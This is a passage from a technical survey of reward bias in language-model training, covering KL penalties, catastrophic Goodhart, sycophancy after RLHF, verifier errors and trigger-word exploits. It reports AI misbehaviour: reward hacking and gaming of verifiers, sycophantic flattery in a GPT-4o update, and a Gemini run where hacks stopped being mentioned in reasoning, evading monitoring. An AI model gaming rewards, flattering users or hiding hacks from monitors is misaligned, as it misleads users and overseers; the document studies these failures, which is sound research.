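DPO, which fits a policy directly to comparisons, relies on the formula and has no guarantee even for the training reward. In an example from Gopalan and colleagues, three answers have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy's single parameter can raise the first answer's probability only by lowering the second's. If most comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO raises the first answer's probability, and the average reward falls below its starting value even though every label follows the true reward. A drop in true reward after DPO is therefore weak evidence of reward bias.

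### Weakening the penalty

To see how bias affects the true reward, multiply it by a factor $c$, so that $\tilde r=r+cb$. The logarithm of $\pi^*(y)$ then changes with $c$ at the rate $(b(y)-\bar b)/\lambda$, where $\bar b$ is the average of $b$ under $\pi^*$. The expected true reward changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dc}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]=\sum_y\pi^*(y)\,r(y)\,\frac{b(y)-\bar b}{\lambda}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,b)}{\lambda}.$$

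The covariance is over the tilted policy's answers, so its sign can change as the bias grows. When the covariance is positive, more bias raises the true reward. For instance, a reward model that doubles every true reward has the same effect as an accurate one with half the KL penalty.

The same calculation for the penalty itself shows that the expected true reward rises with $1/\lambda$ at the rate $\mathrm{Cov}(r,\tilde r)$, which exactly matches the local condition for the natural gradient from the previous section. Under the natural gradient without a penalty, each answer's logit grows at a rate equal to its training reward, up to a constant shared by all answers, so the policy is $\pi^*$ after a training time of $1/\lambda$. In this idealised case, a KL penalty and early stopping protect the true reward in exactly the same way.

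Whether a KL penalty can prevent harm depends on the error in the reward. If the reference model solves half the problems properly at $s_2$ in the two-step problem, and fakes earn $w=1.5$, the share of proper solutions is 27% at $\lambda=0.5$ and less than 1% at $\lambda=0.1$. With this error, the program is worse than the reference model at every finite $\lambda$, though a larger $\lambda$ limits the damage.

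Other errors do harm only when the penalty is weak. In an example by Gans, a model can give three answers, and the true reward for each is the probability that users would accept it: 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The training reward is a weighted average of this probability (60%) and an irrelevant feature that is strongest in the third answer (40%). The scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so $b$ is $-0.28$, $-0.12$ and $0.24$. The reference model gives the first two answers 49% of the time each and the third only 2%. Across answers sampled from the reference model, the training reward has a correlation of 0.88 with the true reward, so a developer who tested the reward model on them would think it a good guide. The table applies the formula to this example.

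| $\lambda$ | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Training reward | True acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 92% | 2% | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Towards 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first the tilt mainly moves probability from the second answer to the first, which is an improvement. The third answer scores 0.02 more than the first. This difference multiplies its odds relative to the first by only 1.22 at $\lambda=0.1$, but by 55 at $\lambda=0.005$. True acceptance falls below the reference model's once $\lambda$ is less than about 0.008.

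Gans recommends a larger $\lambda$ when the reward may be wrong. In this example, though, $\lambda=0.1$ loses part of the available improvement. The training reward can't be used to find the best setting because it rises with each row down the table.

### Errors too large for the penalty

If reward errors are independent of the true reward, then for a given $\lambda$ the expected true reward is the same as it would be with an accurate reward. The tilt multiplies the total probability of answers with true reward $r$ by a factor that depends on $r$ and by the reference model's average of $e^{b/\lambda}$ over those answers. Independence makes this average the same for every $r$, so it cancels.

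Errors that are independent of the true reward still move the policy further from the reference model. Suppose the true reward $r$ and the error $b$ are independent and normally distributed with variance 1 under the reference model. If the policy's KL divergence from the reference model can be at most 2 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural), optimizing $r$ raises the average true reward by 2, but optimizing $r + b$ raises it by only about 1.4.

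The cancellation requires $e^{b/\lambda}$ to have a finite average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, which violate this condition. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$ with $t>0$. The average is then infinite and the penalised objective has no maximum, however large the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ is.

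Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies have an arbitrarily high training reward and an arbitrarily small divergence from the reference model. The proof picks a high threshold $t$ and raises the probability of answers that score above it to $c/t$. These answers contribute at least $c$ to the average reward, and the cost in divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(\tilde r>t)}.$$

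For example, suppose the reference model's answers score above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, and let $c=10$. With $t=1{,}000$, the policy has to give these answers 1% of the time, and its KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.15 nats. With $t=1{,}000{,}000$, it gives them once in 100,000 answers, and the divergence is 0.0003 nats. The average training reward rises by about 10 or more in both cases.

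The second policy is almost identical to the reference model, so users would notice no difference. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, a divergence of $D$ nats can change its average by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, which is 0.012 here. The penalty still prevents a large loss of true reward, but a high penalised objective no longer indicates improvement. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

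A policy gradient may never find such a policy, because it may never sample the relevant answers. Kwa and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They also note that a real model has finitely many possible answers, so its rewards cannot strictly be heavy-tailed, though they can behave that way over the range that matters. Bounded rewards avoid the problem, but imposing a bound can introduce bias. For example, capping a share-trading program's reward for profit leaves it with no incentive to avoid a rare, enormous loss.

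Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for this defect. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were close to a normal distribution, which has light tails. Its scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to classify. An automated search for high-scoring token sequences found only extremely improbable ones with modest scores. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible texts.

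Even light-tailed errors can limit the true reward if they depend on it. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which the true reward is normally distributed with variance 1. Only answers with a true reward between −1 and 1 have errors, which have a variance of 4 and average zero at every level of true reward. The highest scores then come almost entirely from overrated answers of middling quality. At $\lambda=0.5$, the formula gives an expected true reward of 2 with an accurate reward model and about 0.5 with this one. As the penalty weakens, the first grows without limit, but the second never gets far above 1.

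### Overoptimisation and answer length

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made this kind of failure well known in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They found that with small reward models, performance on the true objective starts to fall if the KL divergence grows too large.

Kwa and colleagues point out that this decline does not fit their own measurements if errors are independent of quality, because light-tailed, independent errors should not cause one. They favour the explanation that the errors are not independent. An answer that exploits the reward model may have features that people actively dislike. But they also allow that a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that the models Gao and colleagues used had heavier tails than the open ones.

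Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* that a fixed reward model becomes less accurate during training as the policy moves away from the answers in the reward model's training data, for which $b$ is smaller.

Huang and colleagues' method, R2M, updates the reward model throughout training and gives it the policy's hidden states, the numbers the network computes while processing an answer. The reward therefore depends on the policy's parameters, so the identity is not exact. Adding R2M to RLOO still raised the win rate by 6.3% on a summarisation task and by 5.2% to 8.0% on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model compares answers.

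Answer length heads their list of patterns that policies exploit, followed by formatting and superficial cues such as emojis. The tilt predicts how much a length bias should matter. Suppose the reward model adds $k$ for each token, and that under the reference model lengths are normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$ and unrelated to the rest of the reward. The average length then increases by

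$$\frac{k\sigma^2}{\lambda}.$$

If a reward model adds 0.05 per 100 tokens and lengths have a standard deviation of 100 tokens, answers become 50 tokens longer at $\lambda=0.1$ and 100 tokens longer at $\lambda=0.05$. A developer could test this by estimating $k$ before training and comparing the predicted and actual growth.

Huang and colleagues did not estimate $k$, and their evidence on length is indirect. AlpacaEval 2 also reports a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers. R2M raised this rate by 2.9% to 6.1%, less than it raised the unadjusted rate, so length may account for part of the unadjusted gain. That is consistent with a length term in the judge's scores but does not isolate its effect. Longer answers after training would not isolate it either, because standard GRPO divides by answer length, which can make answers longer even with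 an accurate reward.

### Agreement with the user

Researchers have found that language models often endorse a user's mistaken belief instead of correcting it, a tendency called sycophancy, and that it often becomes stronger after training on human preferences. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive this increase from the exponential tilt.

Let $A(y)$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects the belief. With a KL penalty, the rate of agreement changes by

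$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[A]=\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(A,\,e^{\tilde r/\lambda}\big)\approx\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(A,\tilde r).$$

Both covariances are over the reference model's answers, so a developer can estimate them before training starts. The approximation holds when the penalty is strong. If the reference model agrees with probability $p$ and agreeing answers score $\Delta$ more on average than correcting ones, training raises that probability by approximately $p(1-p)\Delta/\lambda$. With $p=0.3$, $\Delta=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.5$, agreement rises from 30% to about 38%. With the same $\Delta$ and $\lambda$, agreement rises by less than half a percentage point in a model that starts at 1%.

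Under a weaker penalty, agreement can rise even when agreeing answers score lower on average. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0.2, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1% score 1. Correcting answers have the higher average, and at $\lambda=0.5$ agreement falls. At $\lambda=0.1$, the average of $e^{\tilde r/\lambda}$ is about 221 for agreeing answers and 7 for correcting ones, so the few agreeing answers that score 1 make agreement rise sharply.

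Shapira and colleagues trace the gap $\Delta$ to the annotators' preferences. If the Bradley–Terry model fits these preferences exactly, $\Delta$ equals the average log-odds with which annotators prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. This average can be negative even when annotators choose the agreeing answer in most comparisons. For example, if they choose it 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth, they choose it in 54% of all comparisons. But the average log-odds is about $-0.09$, so the learned reward slightly favours correction.

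To measure the gap, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added either a mistaken suggestion from the user or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

This gap is in $\tilde r$, not in $b$ alone. If correcting a false belief always deserves the higher true reward, the bias towards agreement on these prompts must be larger than the difference in true reward. The other prompts may have a smaller bias, which slows the policy's progress towards correction without reversing it.

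They then tested whether the sign of the gap predicts whether agreement rises or falls under best-of-$N$ selection, which draws $N$ answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. As $N$ grew, agreement became more common on prompts with a positive gap and less common on those with a negative gap. The gaps came from a different model's answers, so they did not simply describe the same samples.

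The experiment therefore supports an additive error with a known direction, but it did not test the size of the change. Another limitation is that best-of-$N$ selects answers without updating a policy. For training, Shapira and colleagues report only that a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than its starting model.

They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, because someone who makes a mistake in the prompt will also prefer an answer that repeats it.

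### User ratings in GPT-4o

ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect ratings in this way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, released on 25 April 2025, whose training used these ratings as an additional reward. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

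According to OpenAI, user ratings can favour agreeable answers, and the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Changing the weights in a sum of rewards can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores flattering answers 0.2 below candid ones, and user ratings score them 0.3 above. If the ratings have 20% of the weight, flattering answers score 0.10 lower overall. If the ratings have half the weight, flattering answers score 0.05 higher. With a KL coefficient of $\lambda=0.1$, the 20% weighting cuts the odds of flattery to 37% of the reference model's, and the equal weighting raises them by 65%.

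These numbers are illustrative, because OpenAI published neither the weights nor the size of any bias. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI suspected that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone combined to cause the problem. The case is consistent with an additive bias from user ratings, but the effect of that bias cannot be separated from the effects of the other changes.

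The tests before release had the same weakness as the reward. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their thumbs ratings, preferences and usage. The results looked good, as expected of a model trained to earn such ratings. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI has since said it will add such a test.

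### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

The unintended part of the reward was easier to identify in a case at Google. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the reasoning the model wrote before answering. The designers wanted fewer shortcuts, but the penalty also lowered the reward for mentioning one. If $m$ is 1 when the reasoning mentions a shortcut and 0 otherwise, the bias is roughly $b=-\kappa m$ for some positive $\kappa$.

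Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the results of a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. During training, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

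The odds of a silent hack relative to an open one therefore rose by a factor of 4.5, which a penalty of $\kappa=1.5\lambda$ would produce in the exponential tilt. Such a penalty does not change the odds of a silent hack relative to an honest solution, so by itself it should reduce total hacking. The 26% increase must have another cause, presumably that hacks still earned reward from the rest of the training signal.

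Google also had a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to whatever assigned the reward, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This comparison makes the case better evidence of an additive term than the GPT-4o update is, but the comparison rests on two small runs, and the size of the penalty is unknown.

The three percentages measure different things. If the solution features track the number of hacks, silent hacks roughly quadrupled and openly mentioned ones fell by only about 10%, while related words fell by 61%. Anyone monitoring this run by counting those words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

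## Errors of automatic verifiers as a reward bias

A verifier that marks answers right or wrong can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. If the probability of each error depends only on whether the answer is right, these errors change the length of the gradient but not its direction, unless the verifier does no better than chance. If the probability also depends on how the answer is written, the policy can learn to write the kind of answer that the verifier wrongly accepts.

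### Errors that depend only on correctness

Let $r$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the verifier accepts wrong answers at the false-positive rate $\rho_+$ and rejects right ones at the false-negative rate $\rho_-$. On average, a wrong answer earns $\rho_+$ too much and a right one $\rho_-$ too little, so

$$b=\rho_+-(\rho_++\rho_-)\,r.$$

The constant $\rho_+$ is the same for every answer and does not affect the gradient. The rest of $b$ is a multiple of $r$, which gives $\nabla B=-(\rho_++\rho_-)\nabla J$ and

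$$\nabla J+\nabla B=(1-\rho_+-\rho_-)\,\nabla J=Y\,\nabla J.$$

$Y$ is Youden's index, the verifier's true-positive rate $1-\rho_-$ minus its false-positive rate $\rho_+$. With $\rho_+=0.1$ and $\rho_-=0.2$, the reward has a bias of 0.1 for a wrong answer and $-0.2$ for a right one. The index is 0.7, so the expected update has the right direction and 70% of the right length. A learning rate 1.43 times as high would restore the length but also magnify the random error in each update. At $Y=0$, the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often and the expected update is zero. When $Y<0$, the policy learns to give wrong answers.

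The constant stops being harmless if the model can avoid being marked. In the two-step problem, a program that skips earns 0, and a program that attempts the problem has some chance of a false positive. With these error rates at $s_2$,

$$J+B=\gamma p\,(\rho_++Yq).$$

At $p=q=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the gradient is $(0.056,\,0.044)$ instead of $(0.0625,\,0.0625)$. The second component, which favours solving problems properly, shrinks by 30%, while the first, which favours attempting them, shrinks by only 10%. Training a language model with no reward for saying it doesn't know creates the same incentive to guess.

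Error rates may also differ between prompts, so that each prompt's gradient has its own factor $Y$. Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors, describe a verifier without reference answers that rejected 49.0% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest. A policy trained with it would learn at most about half as much as it should from the hard problems, and less if the verifier also accepted wrong answers to them. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that earlier analyses treat errors as independent. According to Gupta and Joshi, it found a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same prompt, though differences in difficulty may explain part of this.

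Training can still improve a model when the index is negative for some prompts. In one experiment in the review, the training program reversed every mark on 40% of the questions, so those questions had an index of $-1$ and the rest had an index of 1. The average was 0.2, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.85% when all the marks were correct. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% of the questions had reversed marks, although the average index was higher, at 0.4.

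With a KL penalty, a lower index also changes the policy that training converges to, so training for longer does not make up for it. The exponential tilt contains $Yr/\lambda$ instead of $r/\lambda$, so the verifier has the same effect as an accurate one with a penalty of $\lambda/Y$. If the reference model solves half the problems and $\lambda=0.5$, the best policy solves 88% with an accurate verifier, 80% at $Y=0.7$ and 65% at $Y=0.3$.

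### The error rates of verifiers in use

Rule-based checkers of mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting right answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the answers these checkers accept are right, but the checkers reject 7% to 14% of right answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% in general science. Many of these errors come from differences in notation, such as when a checker treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. Language models used as verifiers more often err by accepting wrong answers. The table gives error rates from the review and the index calculated from them.

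| Verifier | False positives | False negatives | $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Reward model AceMath-7B-RM, artificially corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Weak judge, medical criteria | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
| Weak judge, science criteria | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |

Every index is well above zero, so if errors depended only on correctness, all five verifiers would train a policy in the right direction. But these rates are for a fixed set of answers and can change when the answers do. In one study, a verifier without reference answers caught 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones.

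### Youden's index under GRPO

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, so its update differs from $Y\nabla J$. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the effect of this division. Let $\omega$ be the probability that the policy answers a prompt wrongly. The verifier accepts a share $\tilde m=\rho_++Y(1-\omega)$ of the answers, and in a large group the rewards have standard deviation $S=\sqrt{\tilde m(1-\tilde m)}$. The average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by $Y/S$.

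If one parameter sets the log-odds of a wrong answer, its gradient is $-\omega(1-\omega)\,Y/S$. A small change in the log-odds changes $\omega$ by $\omega(1-\omega)$ times as much, so with learning rate $\eta$,

$$\frac{d\omega}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{Y}{S}\,\big[\omega(1-\omega)\big]^2.$$

Everything on the right except $Y$ is positive, so the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero if $Y>0$, stays constant if $Y=0$ and grows towards one if $Y<0$. When the policy has several ways of being right or wrong, the equation gains another positive factor, which doesn't affect whether the share grows or shrinks. Rad and colleagues summarise the result for positive $Y$ as "rate, not fate", meaning that errors slow learning but do not change where it ends. They also show that a KL penalty makes the share settle at a stable point between zero and one instead.

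They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,239 Python problems. They marked each program using unit tests, then flipped the marks at random at chosen rates. They used groups of eight answers and no KL penalty, trained for 1,410 steps, and repeated each setting five times. The untrained model solved 12.8% of 594 validation problems at the first attempt.

| $Y$ | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved |
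|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction at zero agrees with the theory. The size of the collapse at $-0.1$ is harder to explain, because the misleading signal was only a tenth as strong as the accurate one. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model wrote longer programs, which the software cut off and marked as wrong, lowering the index further. The experiment also doesn't show whether "rate, not fate" holds in the long run, because the scores still differed when training stopped. Rad and colleagues say they can't tell whether the noisy runs would have caught up.

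In the two rows with $Y=0.3$, false positives lower the score by 1.4 points more than false negatives do, or about eight problems. The divisor $S$ may explain the difference. On a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, the checker with false negatives accepts about 4% of answers, so $S$ is 0.19. The checker with false positives accepts 74%, so $S$ is 0.44. In a large group, the update is therefore 2.3 times as large with false negatives as with false positives. In groups of eight the ratio is only about 1.25, because the checker with false negatives accepts no answers in most groups, and those groups produce no update.

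This advantage should reverse once the model solves more than half the problems. Rad and colleagues also derive that late in training the share of wrong answers falls as $1/t^2$ without false negatives, but only as $1/t$ with them. They present these rates as evidence that false positives do more harm, but the rates support the opposite conclusion. Their finding applies to a model that rarely succeeds and may not hold for a strong one.

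### Errors that depend on how the answer is written

Real verifiers make more mistakes on some kinds of answer than on others. Let $T$ be a group of answers to a prompt, such as those that begin with a certain word. Let $P$ be the group's total probability and $\tilde r_T$ its average training reward. If one parameter raises the logits of all the answers in $T$ together, its gradient is the sum of theirs:

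$$\sum_{y\in T}\pi(y)\big(\tilde r(y)-\tilde m\big)=P\,(\tilde r_T-\tilde m).$$

So the initial push towards a group of answers is its frequency times its reward advantage, the amount by which its average reward exceeds the policy's. Writing $r_T$ and $b_T$ for the group's average true reward and average error, we can split the push into

$$P\,(r_T-m)+P\,(b_T-\bar b).$$

Suppose a policy gets 20% of its answers right, and 10% of its answers contain a word that makes the verifier accept them. Only 5% of the answers with the word are right. The true reward pushes against the word with a strength of $0.1\times(0.05-0.2)=-0.015$. The average error is 0.95 for answers with the word and 0.095 overall, so the bias pushes towards the word with a strength of $0.1\times0.855=0.0855$. The net push towards the word is 0.0705. If the word appeared in only one answer in a thousand, the net push would be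 about 0.0008, and the word might never become common.

At the start of training, this verifier rejects no right answers and accepts 12% of wrong ones, so $Y=0.88$, almost the same as for the rule-based checker on MATH-500. But the policy with the highest training reward uses the word in every answer, and if the accuracy of answers with the word doesn't change, that policy is right 5% of the time.

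### Trigger words in arithmetic training

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, created such errors on purpose. The models added and subtracted a series of decimal numbers, so a program could always compute the right answer. The researchers altered the verifier's marks in a known way and tracked true accuracy throughout. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for 500 steps, with four answers per question. Each row of the table is a separate pair of runs from the same starting models.

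| Verifier | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Accurate | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers with displayed formulas | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
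| Accepts answers containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The random errors did limited damage, as expected from Youden's index. Both random settings have an index of 0.5, but false positives hurt the Qwen model more than false negatives did, while the reverse was true for the OLMo model. The ordering Rad and colleagues found therefore does not always hold.

The two trigger words had very different effects because the model used them in different kinds of answers. The Qwen model put "Certainly" at the start of otherwise ordinary solutions. Once nearly every answer contained the word, the verifier accepted nearly everything, so all advantages were close to zero, learning stopped and accuracy stayed where it was. With "python", the model wrote code that it could not run, followed by a made-up output. Training kept rewarding this until the model had almost stopped giving right answers.

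Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. It is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have under an accurate verifier, so it equals the first part of the push divided by $PS$. They tested it in 51 further runs, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of these runs show the pattern:

| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
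|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The phrase "reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was about as bad a sign, but the model dropped the phrase and learned to solve the problems. The formula for the push explains part of this difference. A false positive and a right answer earn the same reward, so the more common of the two initially gains more. Rad and colleagues found the same competition among right answers, where the method most common at the start eventually displaces the others. Frequency alone doesn't determine the outcome here, because the same phrase works on every question while the right number differs between questions.

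The initial gradient does not fully predict what a policy will learn, because advantages change as the policy improves. When the "python" trigger worked only half the time, the models did not exploit it and training went almost as well as with the accurate verifier. This happened even though the trigger earned half the full reward on average, far more than a typical answer at the start, when only about one in five was right. The incentive to use the trigger disappeared once ordinary solutions were right more than half the time.

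The same comparison fits the run in which the trigger worked 80% of the time. The Qwen model's accuracy began to collapse but recovered after about 100 steps. Training with an accurate verifier can bring this model to 85.6% accuracy, so solving the problems eventually gives a slightly higher average reward than using the trigger. When the trigger always works, it is rewarded every time, so solving the problems cannot give a higher reward.

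Models can work around false negatives more easily than false positives. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so at the start of training it rejected almost every right answer and its index was near zero. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then learned arithmetic. The OLMo model instead inserted repetitive words that confused the language detector. Right answers that the detector did not classify as English still earned full reward, so the bias delayed learning but did not remove the incentive to answer correctly.

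An error rate measured before training is therefore a poor predictor of the damage. In another comparison, the verifier accepted numbers close to the right one. Restricting this tolerance to one side of the right number removed half of the false positives but led to worse results, especially for OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided error taught the models to overestimate or underestimate systematically.

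Their triggers are artificial, but verifiers in use have similar ones. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols and stock phrases that open a line of reasoning made Llama-3-70B, used as a judge, accept wrong answers 80.6% of the time on average. In a training run with a judge that had this weakness, 94.26% of the policy's outputs eventually consisted only of "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers. A trigger affects training only if the policy can find it. An instruction-tuned Qwen model that Egashira and colleagues trained never wrote "python", so the faulty verifier did not harm it.

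### Leaky test suites

Unit tests for code also make systematic errors, because a wrong program that passes a weak test will pass it every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect in a preregistered experiment. The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. An extended version adds about a hundred automatically generated tests per task. Zhang trained one set of models on the original tests and another on the extra tests, using the same 250 tasks and settings for both. The main experiment trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters using GRPO without a KL penalty, with five runs of 400 steps for each set of tests.

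The models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more training reward. On 292 tasks not used in training, all marked with the extra tests, they scored 0.20 points lower, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower. The weak tests therefore inflated the training reward without measurably reducing the models' ability.

Some of the inflation came from faults in the extra tests, which rejected some acceptable programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and judged about 48% to be truly wrong. Most false positives came from a minority of tasks. False positives made up 45.9% of the rewarded programs on tasks that an audit had identified as leaky before training, compared with 2.1% on the others.

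The share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not grow, as it might have if the tests repeatedly rewarded the same mistakes. When a group contains both a right program and a wrong one that passes, both earn the same advantage, so the reward does not favor the wrong one. The wrong programs also shared no common trick. In the largest persistent source of false positives, all 55 truly wrong programs were different, and the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. Unlike a word such as "Certainly", which earns reward on every question, a program that happens to pass three weak tests on one task gives the policy little help in passing the tests of another.

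The comparison could show only limited harm, because training raised accuracy by less than three points even with the extra tests, and the registered margin for an acceptable loss was 1.5 points. Zhang repeated the design with two other small models and found no growth in false positives in 800-step runs either, although the test could have missed a moderate rise for one of them. On unseen tasks with leaky tests, the first model gained 1.6 points less from training with the original tests than with the extra ones, but one of the other models showed the opposite. Larger models and longer tasks may allow tricks that work across tasks, which the experiment could not detect.

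### Why random rewards sometimes raise scores

A reward decided by a coin flip has $\rho_+=\rho_-=0.5$ and an index of zero. Its bias is $b=0.5-r$, so $\nabla B=-\nabla J$ and the expected gradient vanishes. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) nevertheless found in *Spurious Rewards* that GRPO with random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards often did nothing for Llama and OLMo models.

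Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, one of the features of GRPO that make the identity inexact. If clipping limits each token's probability ratio to at most 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, but a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach it, because the limit would be 1.08. Clipping can therefore restrict increases in the probability of rare tokens but not of very common ones, so even random rewards will tend to strengthen what the model already does. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code without running it, and the share of such answers rose from 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards. If reasoning in code helps with mathematics, accuracy rises too.

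Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They trained the same model with random rewards and found that scores often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. In their runs, clipping mainly made the model's answers less varied, which did not reliably improve them.

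Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the benchmark's problems were in the model's original training data. Gupta and Joshi describe a test in which models had to complete each MATH-500 problem from its first 60%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 3.8%. Random rewards might then help the model recall solutions from its training data. On a benchmark free of contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

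Chen and colleagues think the strength of the model matters more. A Llama model distilled from a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of training on random rewards without clipping, though its training broke down around step 150. A weaker Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, which may also have seen the benchmark, did not improve as much. The Llama result does not rule out contamination, because both the base model and its teacher show signs of it, as Chen and colleagues note.

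Chen and colleagues' theory for strong models is also incomplete. In a group of $n$ answers with $n_c$ right ones, an accurate verifier gives the right answers a total centred reward of $n_c(n-n_c)/n$. They show that random marks remove all of this total on average, and that both the average loss and the variance of the loss shrink as $n_c$ rises above half the group. In a group of 16, the average loss is 4 with 8 right answers and 1.75 with 14. This can explain why strong models train more smoothly on random rewards. But the average total left is zero in every case, so the calculation does not explain why any model should improve.

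The gains may not be robust. Chen and colleagues cite Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and could make it worse. Gupta and Joshi add that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition. They regard the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

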